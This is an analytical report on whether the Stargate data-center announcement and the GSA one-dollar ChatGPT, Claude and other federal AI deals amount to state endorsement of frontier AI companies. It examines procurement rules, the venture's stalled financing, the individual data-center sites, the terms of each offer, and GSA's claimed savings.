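# Stargate and the one-dollar federal AI deals as state endorsement of frontier AI companies

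## What counts as a state endorsement, and why would it matter to an AI company's critics?

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, US President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a private venture to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). He stood at the White House with the heads of three companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT; Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank; and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle. On 6 August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, began offering federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, for one dollar per agency.

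Both events are examples of state endorsement, a public act by which a government lends its name to a company by praising it, appearing with it or buying from it on publicized terms. OpenAI is a frontier AI company, one of the few developers that build the most capable general-purpose models. Critics of these companies argue that they develop or release AI that creates serious risks and do not adequately control those risks. State endorsement does not answer that argument, but it might change who listens to it, and some people worry that it does. Judging that worry requires being precise about what the government gave OpenAI in each case.

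### Praise, permission, purchase and money

Governments help companies in four ways that are easy to confuse: they praise them, give them permission (permits, land or relaxed rules), buy from them, and fund them through grants, loans or investments.

The January event was mostly praise. Trump (2025), in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, called Altman "by far the leading expert, based on everything I read" and described all three executives as "great geniuses". He said he tells some investors to announce their plans themselves, but would "rather do it this way" with people he knows and respects, and that many others would like the same treatment. Appearing with him was therefore a favor that he gave selectively and that companies wanted. In return, Son said the partners would not have decided to invest had Trump lost the election,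 and Altman told Trump they could not do it without him.

Trump also offered the companies some permission. He promised emergency declarations that would let them generate electricity at their own sites, and he said he would keep Joe Biden's order opening federal land to data centers. Biden had signed that order a week before leaving office, as Just Security noted, which shows that a government can grant permission without praising any particular company. Within hours of his inauguration, Trump had also revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The revocation may well have helped OpenAI more than any compliment, but it applied to every AI developer, so it is weak evidence of any one company's standing.

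The government spent almost nothing on Stargate or the one-dollar deal. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, the venture's own backers, pledged the $500 billion that Trump announced. In August the government did pay OpenAI, but only a nominal price. An ordinary contract gives the seller revenue, and any prestige is extra. OpenAI instead got users inside the government, a foothold for later sales, and the announcement itself. GSA filled that announcement with praise, promising agencies "best-in-class AI technology", and its acting head, Michael Rigas, thanked OpenAI for its partnership.

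### How the government bought ChatGPT

GSA handles property and purchasing for the rest of the federal government. By its own account, it manages more than 360 million rentable square feet of real estate and oversees more than $110 billion in products and services through federal contracts.

GSA's main instrument for buying ordinary commercial goods is the Multiple Award Schedule, which works like a catalog. GSA vets a supplier, agrees prices and terms with it, and lists its products. An agency can then order from the listing without negotiating its own contract. The agreements behind the catalog are "indefinite delivery" contracts under *8.402 General*, a section of the federal purchasing rules. They fix a price for a period and leave the quantity open until a buyer places an order. GSA (2026) advertises millions of commercial products and services in the catalog, and state, local and tribal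 governments may buy from it too.

GSA added OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to the Schedule on 5 August 2025, according to FMLink's *Federal agencies gain access to cutting-edge AI capabilities* (2025). The one-dollar offer for ChatGPT came the next day, and similar offers for Claude and Gemini followed that month. Listing a product and publicizing a deal are separate steps, and neither is a purchase, because the government buys only when an agency orders. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the AI offers, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

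The dollar deals belong to a program called OneGov, which GSA began in April 2025. For decades each agency had negotiated separately for the same software, often through resellers and at different prices. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates one set of prices and terms with each technology supplier for the whole government, and it prefers to deal directly with the maker. Federal News Network's *What's missing from GSA's OneGov strategy* (2025) reported that GSA was promoting the strategy before any strategy document existed. FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* counted nearly two dozen deals in about nine months, with suppliers as different as Microsoft and Uber.

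Readers may take approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, for something broader than it is. FedRAMP runs a standard security assessment for cloud services, which a supplier passes once and agencies then reuse. The assessors examine whether a service is secure enough to hold government data. Safety critics mostly ask whether the AI model itself is dangerous and whether its developer can control it, and a product can pass the security review without those questions being settled. The security reviews also lagged behind the sales. FedRAMP began giving priority to chatbots for federal workers on 18 August 2025, after the first one-dollar offer (FedRAMP, 2025). At the end of that year, GSA's *AI in action* (2025) still listed the first three authorizations on one new fast track as expected in January.

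### Is buying the same as endorsing?

Officially, a federal contract is not an endorsement. The Interior Department's *Other Improper Business Practices* tells contracting staff that a contract award "does not signify endorsement" of what the department buys. The contract clause in GSA's *Restriction on Advertising* (1999) bars a contractor from mentioning its contract in advertising in a way that implies that the White House or any other federal body endorses the product or considers it better than others. The purpose, according to GSA's *Other Improper Business Practices*, is to prevent the appearance of government bias toward any product.

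The clause restricts sellers but not GSA itself. In August 2025 GSA described the technology as best in class, and its purchasing commissioner, Josh Gruenbaum, encouraged other American AI companies to "follow OpenAI's lead". If OpenAI had bought an advertisement citing the contract as proof of the same superiority, it would have done what the policy is meant to prevent. GSA also requires the clause only in contracts that it expects to exceed the "simplified acquisition threshold", the value below which agencies may use simpler procedures. A one-dollar order would not reach that threshold by itself.

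A parallel rule bars federal employees from using their position to endorse a product, service or enterprise, with a few exceptions such as a legal duty to promote something, according to the Department of the Interior's *Strengthening Your Ethics Muscle*. In March 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged television viewers to buy shares in the carmaker Tesla, which Fortune (2025) called risky for him because of that rule. A week earlier Trump, whose praise carries further than any other official's, had recommended that Americans buy a Tesla car. He ran no such risk because the definition of "employee" in the eCFR's *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* excludes the President and Vice President for most purposes, including this one.

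These rules make sense only if a government's name is worth something to a seller, which is some reason to take the worry about Stargate and the dollar deals seriously. An executive at a government reseller told FedScoop that a OneGov offer is still "like any other line item" on the Schedule, and that agencies had read too much into the press releases. That seems right about the transaction, but outsiders see the press releases. Announcing a catalog entry as a landmark partnership in support of the president's AI plan turns a very weak endorsement into a considerably stronger one.

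### What a pressure campaign threatens

Critics seldom have direct power over a company. An advocacy group cannot order OpenAI to delay a model or publish its test results, but it can appeal to the people OpenAI depends on. In a pressure campaign, critics publicize a grievance against the company and ask customers to cancel, staff to object or resign, investors to stay away, or regulators and legislators to step in. The threat alone often makes managers concede, because they don't know how many customers would cancel and don't want to risk it.

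Government approval could weaken each of these threats. A bank choosing an AI system, for example, cannot easily judge a model's dangers for itself, and may treat federal adoption as a sign that somebody competent has checked. OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. A campaigner who wants the bank to cancel now has to explain why so many public bodies have not done so.

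The reaction of uneasy employees is harder to predict. Managers can tell them that their work serves the country. Altman presented the dollar deal in a similar way when he spoke of putting AI in the hands of "the people serving our country". But an engineer who dislikes the administration might well draw the opposite conclusion and object more loudly.

The main investor fear that a safety campaign can play on is that the government will one day restrict the product. Trump's promise in January to make things "as easy as it can be" directly addresses that fear. But in the same exchange with reporters, he said the video app TikTok was worth either nothing or a trillion dollars, and that "it all depends on whether or not the United States gives the permit". He then suggested that the United States should receive half of the company in return. Investors who hear this learn that approval is valuable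 and that a president can demand something in return for it.

An endorsement may affect regulators most directly, since many of the officials who could investigate an AI company work for the president who praised it, though Congress, the courts and the state legislatures do not. Unlike praise, a purchase also gives critics a contract whose terms they can ask officials to tighten when it comes up for renewal.

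### The hypothesis in three steps

The worry about Stargate and the dollar deals involves three steps, each leading to the next. First, the state endorses a frontier AI company. Second, customers, investors, officials and the public think better of the company, which gives it legitimacy, the general perception that an organization's actions are proper and appropriate. Third, safety criticism comes to look disloyal because attacking the company resembles attacking a national project. Each step needs its own evidence, since any one could be false even if the others are true.

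The endorsement may be weaker than it looks because government offices do not always agree, so anyone asking whether "the government" approves of Anthropic has to specify which part. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported on 27 October 2026 that GSA had secured agencies a 40% discount on the use of Claude. At the time, Anthropic was in a legal battle with the Pentagon.

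The endorsement may also be real but leave audiences unmoved. Trump praises many businesses. At the Stargate event he mentioned a $20 billion pledge from the property developer DAMAC, and two months later he praised Tesla. If his praise is this common, a sensible listener learns little from any one instance. A listener who distrusts him may think worse of the company he praises.

People can also think better of OpenAI without thinking any worse of its critics. Criticism will look disloyal only if audiences also believe that the company's success is the country's success. Framing AI development as a race with China supplies that belief, because slowing an American company then appears to help a rival state. There are traces of this framing in both events. Trump said of AI that "China is a competitor" and that the money for Stargate and similar projects would normally have gone there. OpenAI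 claimed that Stargate would help to protect American national security, and Rigas tied the government's use of AI to showing that the United States leads the world in it.

People can also call an AI company's critics unpatriotic when the state has not endorsed the company. A senator who believes the US is in an AI race with China can call a safety advocate naive about China whether or not the president has ever appeared with Sam Altman. So one such accusation would not by itself show that Stargate or the one-dollar deals contributed to it. Better evidence would be accusers who cite the endorsement, or critics of endorsed companies facing the charge more often than critics of companies that the government has ignored or fought.

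## What did the White House announce in January 2025, and what came of it?

The first step of the hypothesis is that the state endorsed a frontier AI company. Trump's praise of OpenAI and its partners in front of reporters seems to establish this, but it is less clear what he endorsed. He described a new company with half a trillion dollars to spend. Thirteen months later that company had no staff, while builders in Texas were working on very large data centers under the same name. This report uses "Stargate venture" for the joint company and "Stargate sites" for data centers that carry the name or serve OpenAI, whoever builds them.

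### The speeches

Trump told reporters to put the name Stargate "down in your books". He called it "a new American company that will invest $500 billion at least" in AI infrastructure and said it would create more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". The infrastructure was mostly data centers, which are warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Trump also promised emergency declarations on power, because a large data center can use as much electricity as a city. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before.

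Son said the partners would start deploying $100 billion immediately and aimed to reach $500 billion in four years, or "within your term", as he put it to Trump. He said that he had promised Trump $100 billion in December, that Trump had told him to go for $200 billion, and that he had now come back with $500 billion. Trump, however, said the Stargate money came on top of Son's earlier pledge, and he counted both toward the "nearly $3 trillion of new investments" that he claimed to have secured before the end of his first full business day. None of the speakers explained in their speeches how the partners had arrived at $500 billion or what it would buy.

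All three executives credited Trump. Ellison went furthest, saying the project "would simply be impossible" without the president. Moments later he said the first data centers were already under construction in Abilene, Texas, with ten buildings of half a million square feet each and ten more to follow. He may have meant that the later sites would be impossible without Trump, but he didn't say so.

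When the speakers discussed AI itself, they talked mostly about medicine. Ellison described software that would read patients' health records, and vaccines that would be tailored to one person's cancer in about 48 hours. Son predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches human abilities, would arrive "very, very soon", and that artificial superintelligence would follow. None of the four men mentioned a danger from AGI or superintelligence in his speech. Trump had revoked Biden's order on safe AI the day before.

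In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI made the larger claim that the venture would "provide a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". The company did not explain what the capability was or how anyone would use it for defense, and it described the same infrastructure as "for OpenAI". Two days later the Financial Times reported that the venture would serve only OpenAI, according to *Stargate artificial intelligence project to exclusively serve OpenAI, FT reports* (Shah, 2025). The national-security claim therefore amounts to saying that increasing OpenAI's computing supply helps the country's defense, which may be true but which nobody at the White House tested.

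OpenAI described the investment more cautiously than the president did. It wrote that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion and that the partners were still evaluating sites "as we finalize definitive agreements". Son, however, had just told Trump that they had signed the day before.

### Private money and older plans

SoftBank took financial responsibility for the venture and OpenAI took operational responsibility, with Son as chairman. Semafor's *Trump announces $500B AI investment alongside OpenAI, Softbank, and Oracle* (2025) correctly described it as private investment, but reported that each company was initially committing $100 billion, which OpenAI gave as the initial commitment for the whole venture.

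ITPro's *Stargate project*, an article in a trade publication for technology managers, opened by reporting that the US government had announced $500 billion in funding, although its next paragraph listed the private backers. This is only one outlet's mistake, but it is what one would expect if a presidential announcement makes a private project look like a public one. Analysts at S&P Global (2025) compared Stargate to a privately funded version of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. They also observed that the announcement put political and economic benefits ahead of technical issues and concerns.

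Plans for Stargate predated the Trump administration. In March 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were working on a $100 billion data center project with a supercomputer called Stargate, due in 2028. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ recalled this report when it covered the White House event, but could not tell whether Trump was announcing an update to the same project. The Washington Post reported three days after the event that the companies had worked on the Stargate deal for months before Trump won the election. In February 2024, according to S&P Global, Altman was discussing an even larger investment of $5 trillion to $7 trillion in chip production with the government of the United Arab Emirates and other investors.

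This is hard to reconcile with Son's remark that the partners would not have decided to invest if Trump had lost. Buildings were already going up at Abilene. SoftBank may have waited for the election before committing, as an investor reasonably might, but that would explain only the timing of one partner's decision.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI signed a new agreement with Microsoft, which had been its exclusive cloud provider, and Trump had no part in it. Microsoft kept the right to be asked first whenever OpenAI wanted more computing capacity, but OpenAI could now go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. Without a change like this, OpenAI could hardly have bought as much computing from Oracle as it later did.

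In January 2025 the state could offer permission, and Biden had already given some with his order on federal land, which Trump promised to keep. According to AP's *Biden signs executive order aimed at growing AI infrastructure in the US*, the order also directed agencies to help connect the new sites to the grid and imposed requirements and safeguards on the developers who built there. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) wrote that the order would maintain "America's competitive advantage and safeguard our national security interests". The idea that data centers protect the nation therefore predates Trump, who added a ceremony for one group of companies.

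### Was the money there?

Within a day of the ceremony, Elon Musk wrote on X, his social network, that the partners did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Musk was then leading a cost-cutting effort for Trump, but he also ran xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, and was suing OpenAI. Altman replied that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the first site. He added that what is great for the country is not always best for Musk's companies, and that he hoped Musk would put the country first in his new role.

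Musk was the first prominent person to doubt the venture, and Altman responded almost at once with an appeal to patriotism. The exchange has limited significance, because Musk was questioning a rival's finances, not the safety of its models, and Altman did not mention the president's praise.

Reports from the same week suggest that both men were partly right. According to The Information, SoftBank and OpenAI would each commit $19 billion for a 40% share of the venture, Oracle and MGX would put in smaller sums, and outside partners and lenders would supply the rest. The two lead partners' combined $38 billion was a serious commitment, but well short of the $100 billion that Son had promised to start deploying immediately. OpenAI was losing money and had to raise its share from investors, the largest of which was SoftBank. SoftBank expected to borrow its first $10 billion from the Japanese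 bank Mizuho and other lenders, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it might cover only a tenth of the project with equity. Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, called the venture's backing "quite solid", but SoftBank owns most of Arm, and Arm was one of Stargate's technology partners.

Developers of data centers and power stations commonly finance projects this way, and there is nothing improper about it. They put in a small part of the cost and borrow the rest in stages, once a customer has signed a contract long enough to repay the loan. Here the customer was OpenAI, so the $500 billion depended on whether lenders believed that OpenAI could pay its bills for fifteen or twenty years. Just Security rightly asked at the time whether there was enough demand to match investment on this scale.

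### A company without staff

In June 2025, five months after the ceremony, Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that Stargate was "not formed yet". In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had not completed a single data center deal, and that SoftBank and OpenAI had scaled back their near-term plan to one small data center by the end of the year. Bloomberg reported in August that the venture had not raised the money for its $500 billion budget. It listed American trade policy among the causes, so the government also seems to have made things harder for the partners it had promised to help.

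OpenAI gave a different account in public. In September 2025 it announced five more Stargate sites in the United States, bringing the plans to nearly seven gigawatts and more than $400 billion. Data centers are usually measured in gigawatts because electricity limits how many chips they can run; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI said it was on course to secure the full ten gigawatts and $500 billion by the end of the year, ahead of schedule.

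In February 2026, The Information published the fullest account of what had happened. It reported that the joint venture had no staff. The venture was not actively developing any data centers either, according to The Decoder's summary, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The Information's reporter, Anissa Gardizy, wrote that people in the data center industry, and even inside OpenAI, had a running joke that Stargate was less a master plan than a "vibe". All three companies declined to comment, and The Information relied on three unnamed people involved in the project, but its account agrees with what Catz had said on the record.

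The partners had fallen out over who would own the buildings and control the systems in them. OpenAI wanted its own data centers so it would not depend on other companies' clouds, as Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners* explains. It tried to build them alone but could not get the financing, because lenders would not back projects worth billions from a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. After that failed, it went back to Oracle and SoftBank and dealt with each separately.

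That refusal is one of the few direct tests of whether presidential praise changes how outsiders judge OpenAI. Lenders had seen the ceremony, but they also had their own money at stake and could examine OpenAI's accounts, and the accounts seem to have mattered more to them. The praise may have helped a little, but it did not get OpenAI the loans.

OpenAI also missed its target of securing ten gigawatts through SoftBank and Oracle by the end of 2025, and made up the shortfall with deals with Amazon, Google, the chipmaker AMD and the chip startup Cerebras. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at Davos that working with partners was a deliberate way to protect the balance sheet. By April 2026 the Financial Times had concluded that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture, according to EMSNow's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. By then OpenAI described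 Stargate as an "umbrella for our compute strategy".

### What the two-party contracts built

One of the contracts that replaced the venture is a deal Oracle and OpenAI announced in July 2025 for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity at several American locations, in addition to Abilene. According to The Decoder, the two companies share part of the risk. Both pay if a project runs late or over budget, and both gain if it costs less than planned.

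OpenAI gets its computing at the Abilene campus through several other companies. A partnership of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, the developer Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure develops the campus with bank loans and leases it to Oracle, which provides computing to OpenAI. The Stargate venture does not appear in that chain. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more* reported that two of the eight buildings then planned were running by September 2025, and gave the whole campus's capacity as 1.2 gigawatts. In November 2026 Oracle said that the campus was nearly complete and that OpenAI had trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, there, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

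Oracle's next large campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, is less advanced. Oracle said it had all its permits and that the handover of racks of Nvidia's newest chips was on track for the coming weeks. But Oracle is the seller, and it was trying to reassure investors who had been asking how much it would need to raise and how much it depended on OpenAI. It had raised $20 billion that month, half in stock and half in debt. Oracle also says the OpenAI contract is now "fully funded," which will be easier to judge when the buildings open.

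In September 2026, work was under way in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, on a site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, a page in the research institute Epoch AI's data center directory, projects that the site will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the last quarter of 2028. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a delay of more than a few months would make the site miss the deadline Son set at the White House.

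SoftBank's part of the program took longer to settle. OpenAI had reportedly hoped that a campus in Milam County, Texas, would be the first data center it built for itself, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. OpenAI's staff flew to Japan several times in September and October 2025 to negotiate with Son. In a January 2026 compromise, described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, each company invested $500 million in SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops power and data centers. SB Energy builds and owns the campus, while OpenAI controls the design and rents the site. The campus was under construction at the end of September 2026, with a 15-year contract from OpenAI, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News.

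OpenAI still uses the Stargate name for sites like these. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, it announced a donation with Oracle and Vantage Data Centers to a schools foundation in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and called it the first of many investments in communities connected to Stargate projects.

### Federal land and Japanese money in Ohio

At one site the federal government has provided land as well as praise. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing federal land in Pike County, Ohio, to an affiliate of SB Energy for a data center campus. The land belongs to the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the government enriched uranium during the Cold War. SB Energy promised to pay for a faster cleanup of the site and to invest $4.2 billion in transmission lines with the utility AEP Ohio.

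The campus needs new gas-fired power plants with a capacity of 9.2 gigawatts, and $33.3 billion for them is to come from Japan under the trade and investment agreement that Trump negotiated. The US government's bargaining power helped direct this money to the project, although it is not American taxpayers' money. The department mentioned no federal loan or loan guarantee in its fact sheet. OpenAI's finance chief had suggested a federal guarantee for AI infrastructure in November 2025 but quickly withdrew the idea after a public dispute.

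The department did not name OpenAI in that fact sheet. OpenAI became the tenant five months later, under a 20-year lease that it announced in August 2026. It had owned part of SB Energy since January. OpenAI (2026) said the campus will stand partly on private land and partly on land the department controls, and thanked the Trump administration for its leadership in redeveloping the site.

Reports put the campus at either 10 or 8 gigawatts, and both figures are right. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), a notice from SB Energy's lawyers, describes a 10-gigawatt data center where OpenAI will be the customer for 8 gigawatts of IT capacity. IT capacity counts only the power that the computing equipment can draw. The rest goes mainly to cooling and to losses on the way to the chips. The same difference probably explains why The Decoder lists the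 Milam County campus at one gigawatt and Mynavi News lists it at 753 megawatts.

A year and a half after Trump called Altman the leading expert in his field, lenders again wanted more than OpenAI's own commitment, and its chip supplier, Nvidia, provided the guarantee. Nvidia is providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts and investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, and in return the campus will use only Nvidia chips. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant is found. That includes up to $105 billion of any shortfall if SB Energy has to sell the site, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

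Little of this has been built yet. The Department of Energy says that Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke at SB Energy's groundbreaking ceremony in Pike County, but SoftBank still listed the site as preparing for construction at the end of September 2026. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, supplied mostly over AEP's existing lines, and the full campus in 2032, three years after Trump leaves office. Everything beyond the first stage needs new power plants and transmission lines, and OpenAI made the whole project conditional on permits, environmental reviews and financing. SoftBank also booked a loss of about $3.7 billion in the autumn after it changed its plans for buying power equipment for American data centers, though it says the loss is unrelated to Pike County.

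OpenAI expects the Pike County campus to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. It would take about three campuses of this size to reach the 100,000 jobs Trump announced in January 2025, and more than nine in ten of those jobs would end when construction does.

### The name abroad

OpenAI has also taken the Stargate name to other countries. Stargate UAE, which it announced in May 2025 with the Emirati company G42, Oracle, SoftBank, Nvidia and Cisco, was due to open in 2026. The project depends on the US government because Nvidia needs an export license to ship its best chips there. The British project was to start at Cobalt Park near Newcastle with up to 31,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused it in April 2026 and said it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation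 and energy costs allowed. In Argentina, OpenAI and a local partner signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a site costing up to $25 billion. By May 2026 nothing further had come of it, and the economy ministry said it had not received an application for the country's investment incentives.

### A company, a name or a building program?

Trump announced Stargate as a company, but the company failed. It hired nobody and built nothing, and the partners bypassed it.

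The building program is real, and large even by the standards of the January announcement, but Trump's endorsement explains little of it. Abilene was under way before he took office, and the Texas and New Mexico sites depend on Oracle's borrowing and OpenAI's promise to pay. Pike County is the exception, since the federal government supplied some of the land and helped bring in the money for the power plants. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* reports that one of the partners there said the investment would not have been possible without the administration. That claim is plausible, but Ellison had said much the same about a project whose first buildings were already going up.

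Of everything in the announcement, the Stargate name has lasted best. Trump gave it to a joint venture of four investors, but OpenAI now decides what it covers. The company can use it for a campus that Oracle and Vantage are building in Wisconsin, or for one in Abu Dhabi, without asking the president or showing that the site is connected to his announcement. On the question of legitimacy, OpenAI is the company that received a lasting endorsement from Trump, because it was the customer for everything he described and it kept the name.

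The announcement's value as an endorsement depends on the audience. Prospective lenders examined OpenAI's finances and either turned it down or asked for Nvidia's backing. But someone who read only ITPro's report could have concluded that the US government had put $500 billion into OpenAI's data centers.

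## What are the one-dollar deals, and what did the government get?

The government lent Stargate its name but bought nothing from the venture. In the one-dollar deals it was a customer, so its side of the bargain is easier to check against prices, expiry dates and orders. GSA also puts its savings on AI at about $1.4 billion by September 2026. The prices and dates mostly hold up, but the savings figure is much harder to defend.

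### From offer to order

A OneGov deal usually starts with the supplier. According to GSA's *OneGov IT*, the program's online catalog, a company reads a guide to the requirements and checks that it can maintain a contract on the Multiple Award Schedule, or finds a firm that already holds one. It then sends GSA a spreadsheet of its products and a promotional offer. GSA judges the price using federal spending data, past prices, market research and conversations with agencies and industry. If the two sides agree, GSA announces a limited-time offer and adds it to the catalog.

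Even when the price is a dollar, an agency that wants the product has to follow the ordinary rules for Schedule orders. It collects quotes, records that sellers had a fair opportunity to compete, and gets any internal approvals it needs. It then places the order, usually with a reseller, which holds the Schedule contract and sells the maker's product through it. GSA describes the resellers' role in these early offers as transitional.

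GSA keeps the detailed terms on a discount sheet that only government buyers can open. Everyone else has to rely on press releases, catalog entries and resellers' flyers, which sometimes conflict.

### The offers, company by company

In August 2026 GSA's catalog listed 23 discounts, most of them percentage cuts on ordinary business software such as Adobe's document tools. Only five suppliers, all selling AI products, charged a dollar or less. The table combines those entries and Microsoft's with the terms in GSA's *Buy SI*, a page that GSA last updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the administration now uses in place of "AI".)

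| Company and product | First offer | Who could buy | End of the offer | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency, from 6 August 2025 | Federal agencies | 30 September 2026 | 50% off token use until 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency, from 12 August 2025 | Civilian executive agencies, Congress, the courts | 31 October 2026, after two extensions | 40% off token use until January 2029 |
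| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency, from August 2025 | Federal agencies | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | None announced |
| xAI, Grok for Government | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau, from 25 September 2025 | Federal agencies | 14 March 2027 | None announced |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | Federal agencies | 31 March 2027 | None announced |
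| Microsoft, Copilot | Free for the first year | Federal agencies | Varies by product | None listed |

Meta is missing from the table because anyone can download its Llama models for free, so there was no license price to cut. Neither GSA's August catalog nor its November page listed Meta.

Microsoft's offer was a more familiar kind of promotion. The company made Copilot, its AI assistant, free for a year and offered 25% off its top government office package and 70% off upgrades to that package from the one below. This gave agencies that took the free assistant a reason to spend more on Microsoft's other software. Google also paired its 47-cent Gemini price with 20% off its cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic have no office software or cloud business of that size to sell, so they could earn money from agencies only by charging for their AI.

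The one-dollar versions also had limits that were played down in the announcements. OpenAI promised unlimited use of its advanced models for only 60 days. Anthropic's offer covered its smaller models, Haiku and Sonnet, but not the larger Opus. The *OneGov Initiative* page from Carahsoft, the dealer that sold the offer, advertised Anthropic's "frontier models" to agencies but further down limited them to Haiku and Sonnet. Rigas, GSA's acting head, had said the deal would put "the most advanced American AI models" in the hands of public servants.

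### Was Anthropic's dollar per agency or per user?

Reports differ on whether Anthropic's price was $1 per user. Three say it was: Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026), MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*, and BusinessToday's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. If this is an error, it probably began with GSA, whose catalog entry for Claude read "$1 per User". Will was reporting an update to that website.

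The price was almost certainly one dollar per agency, despite GSA's "per User" entry. When GSA (2025) announced the deal, it headed the term "Access for $1 Per Agency". Carahsoft, the only firm that could sell the offer, priced it per organization on its page, which gave the original expiry date of 10 August 2026. Its later flyer, *GSA OneGov Initiative*, still priced the offer per organization when it ran to 30 September. GSA's "per User" entry gave the same September date, so a change of terms is unlikely to explain why it differs from the flyer.

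For an agency with 5,000 staff, the dispute is over whether it owed $1 or $5,000. Either amount is far less than it would have owed at an ordinary price.

### What the dollar replaced

ChatGPT had been on the GSA Schedule at an ordinary price of $191 per user per year, a spokesperson told the Washington Examiner for *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year, and one with 5,000 users $955,000. Under the offer, either agency paid $1 for the year.

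A later figure suggests that $191 was a realistic price. When OpenAI replaced the dollar deal in September 2026, it said it was waiving a license fee of $15 per user per month, or $180 a year, according to FedScoop.

But agencies may not have been paying even a realistic price. The dollar offer came a day after ChatGPT joined the Schedule, so unless a reseller had listed the product earlier, $191 was the Schedule price for one day. An agency that had planned to buy 500 licenses for its 5,000 staff would have spent $95,500. The dollar deal would have saved it that amount and given it 4,500 licenses it had not intended to buy. Multiplying $191 by the whole staff gives a saving of $955,000, which is ten times too high.

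### Where does $1.4 billion come from?

When GSA announced the new OpenAI deal in September 2026, it put OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion. It attributed about $1.4 billion of that, or five-sixths, to AI agreements, which had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

If GSA had valued one ChatGPT license for each of the 3.5 million employees at $191, the total would have been about $670 million. The $1.4 billion figure works out to $400 per employee, or more than two licenses each.

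The gap may exist because GSA counts an employee once for ChatGPT and again for Gemini or Claude, measures some discounts against higher commercial prices, or includes Microsoft's Copilot or discounted cloud services among its AI savings. Each of these would be defensible if GSA disclosed it, though counting two or three chatbots for one employee would mean claiming savings on products that few agencies would have bought together.

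GSA has not disclosed how it calculated its figures. Its catalog lists the kinds of data it uses to assess value but gives no formula. The September announcement included no baseline price and cited no outside audit. By late October, GSA had raised the AI figure to about $1.6 billion and the total to more than $1.8 billion. MeriTalk and ExecutiveGov (2026) both attributed these numbers to GSA.

GSA promises agencies discounts of 70–90% "on tools your agency already uses". Discounts that large save agencies substantial money on software they were already buying. But few agencies can have been paying for ChatGPT Enterprise on the Schedule before the one-dollar deal, because GSA had only just listed it. The $1.4 billion is therefore probably closer to the list value of what the companies gave away than to any reduction in federal spending.

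### Access, orders and use

The figure of 3.5 million employees counts people who could use an AI tool through their agency. Smeltzer, the GSA official who gave the May 2026 count of orders, spoke of "availability" for the 3.4 million people the orders covered. With more than 120 orders, that averages at most about 28,000 people per order, so whole departments must have ordered for everyone at once, and at a dollar per agency they had no reason to leave anyone out.

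Even 3.5 million is more than the federal government's civilian workforce, which is about two million people outside the Postal Service. The total must include military personnel or contractors, or count some people more than once.

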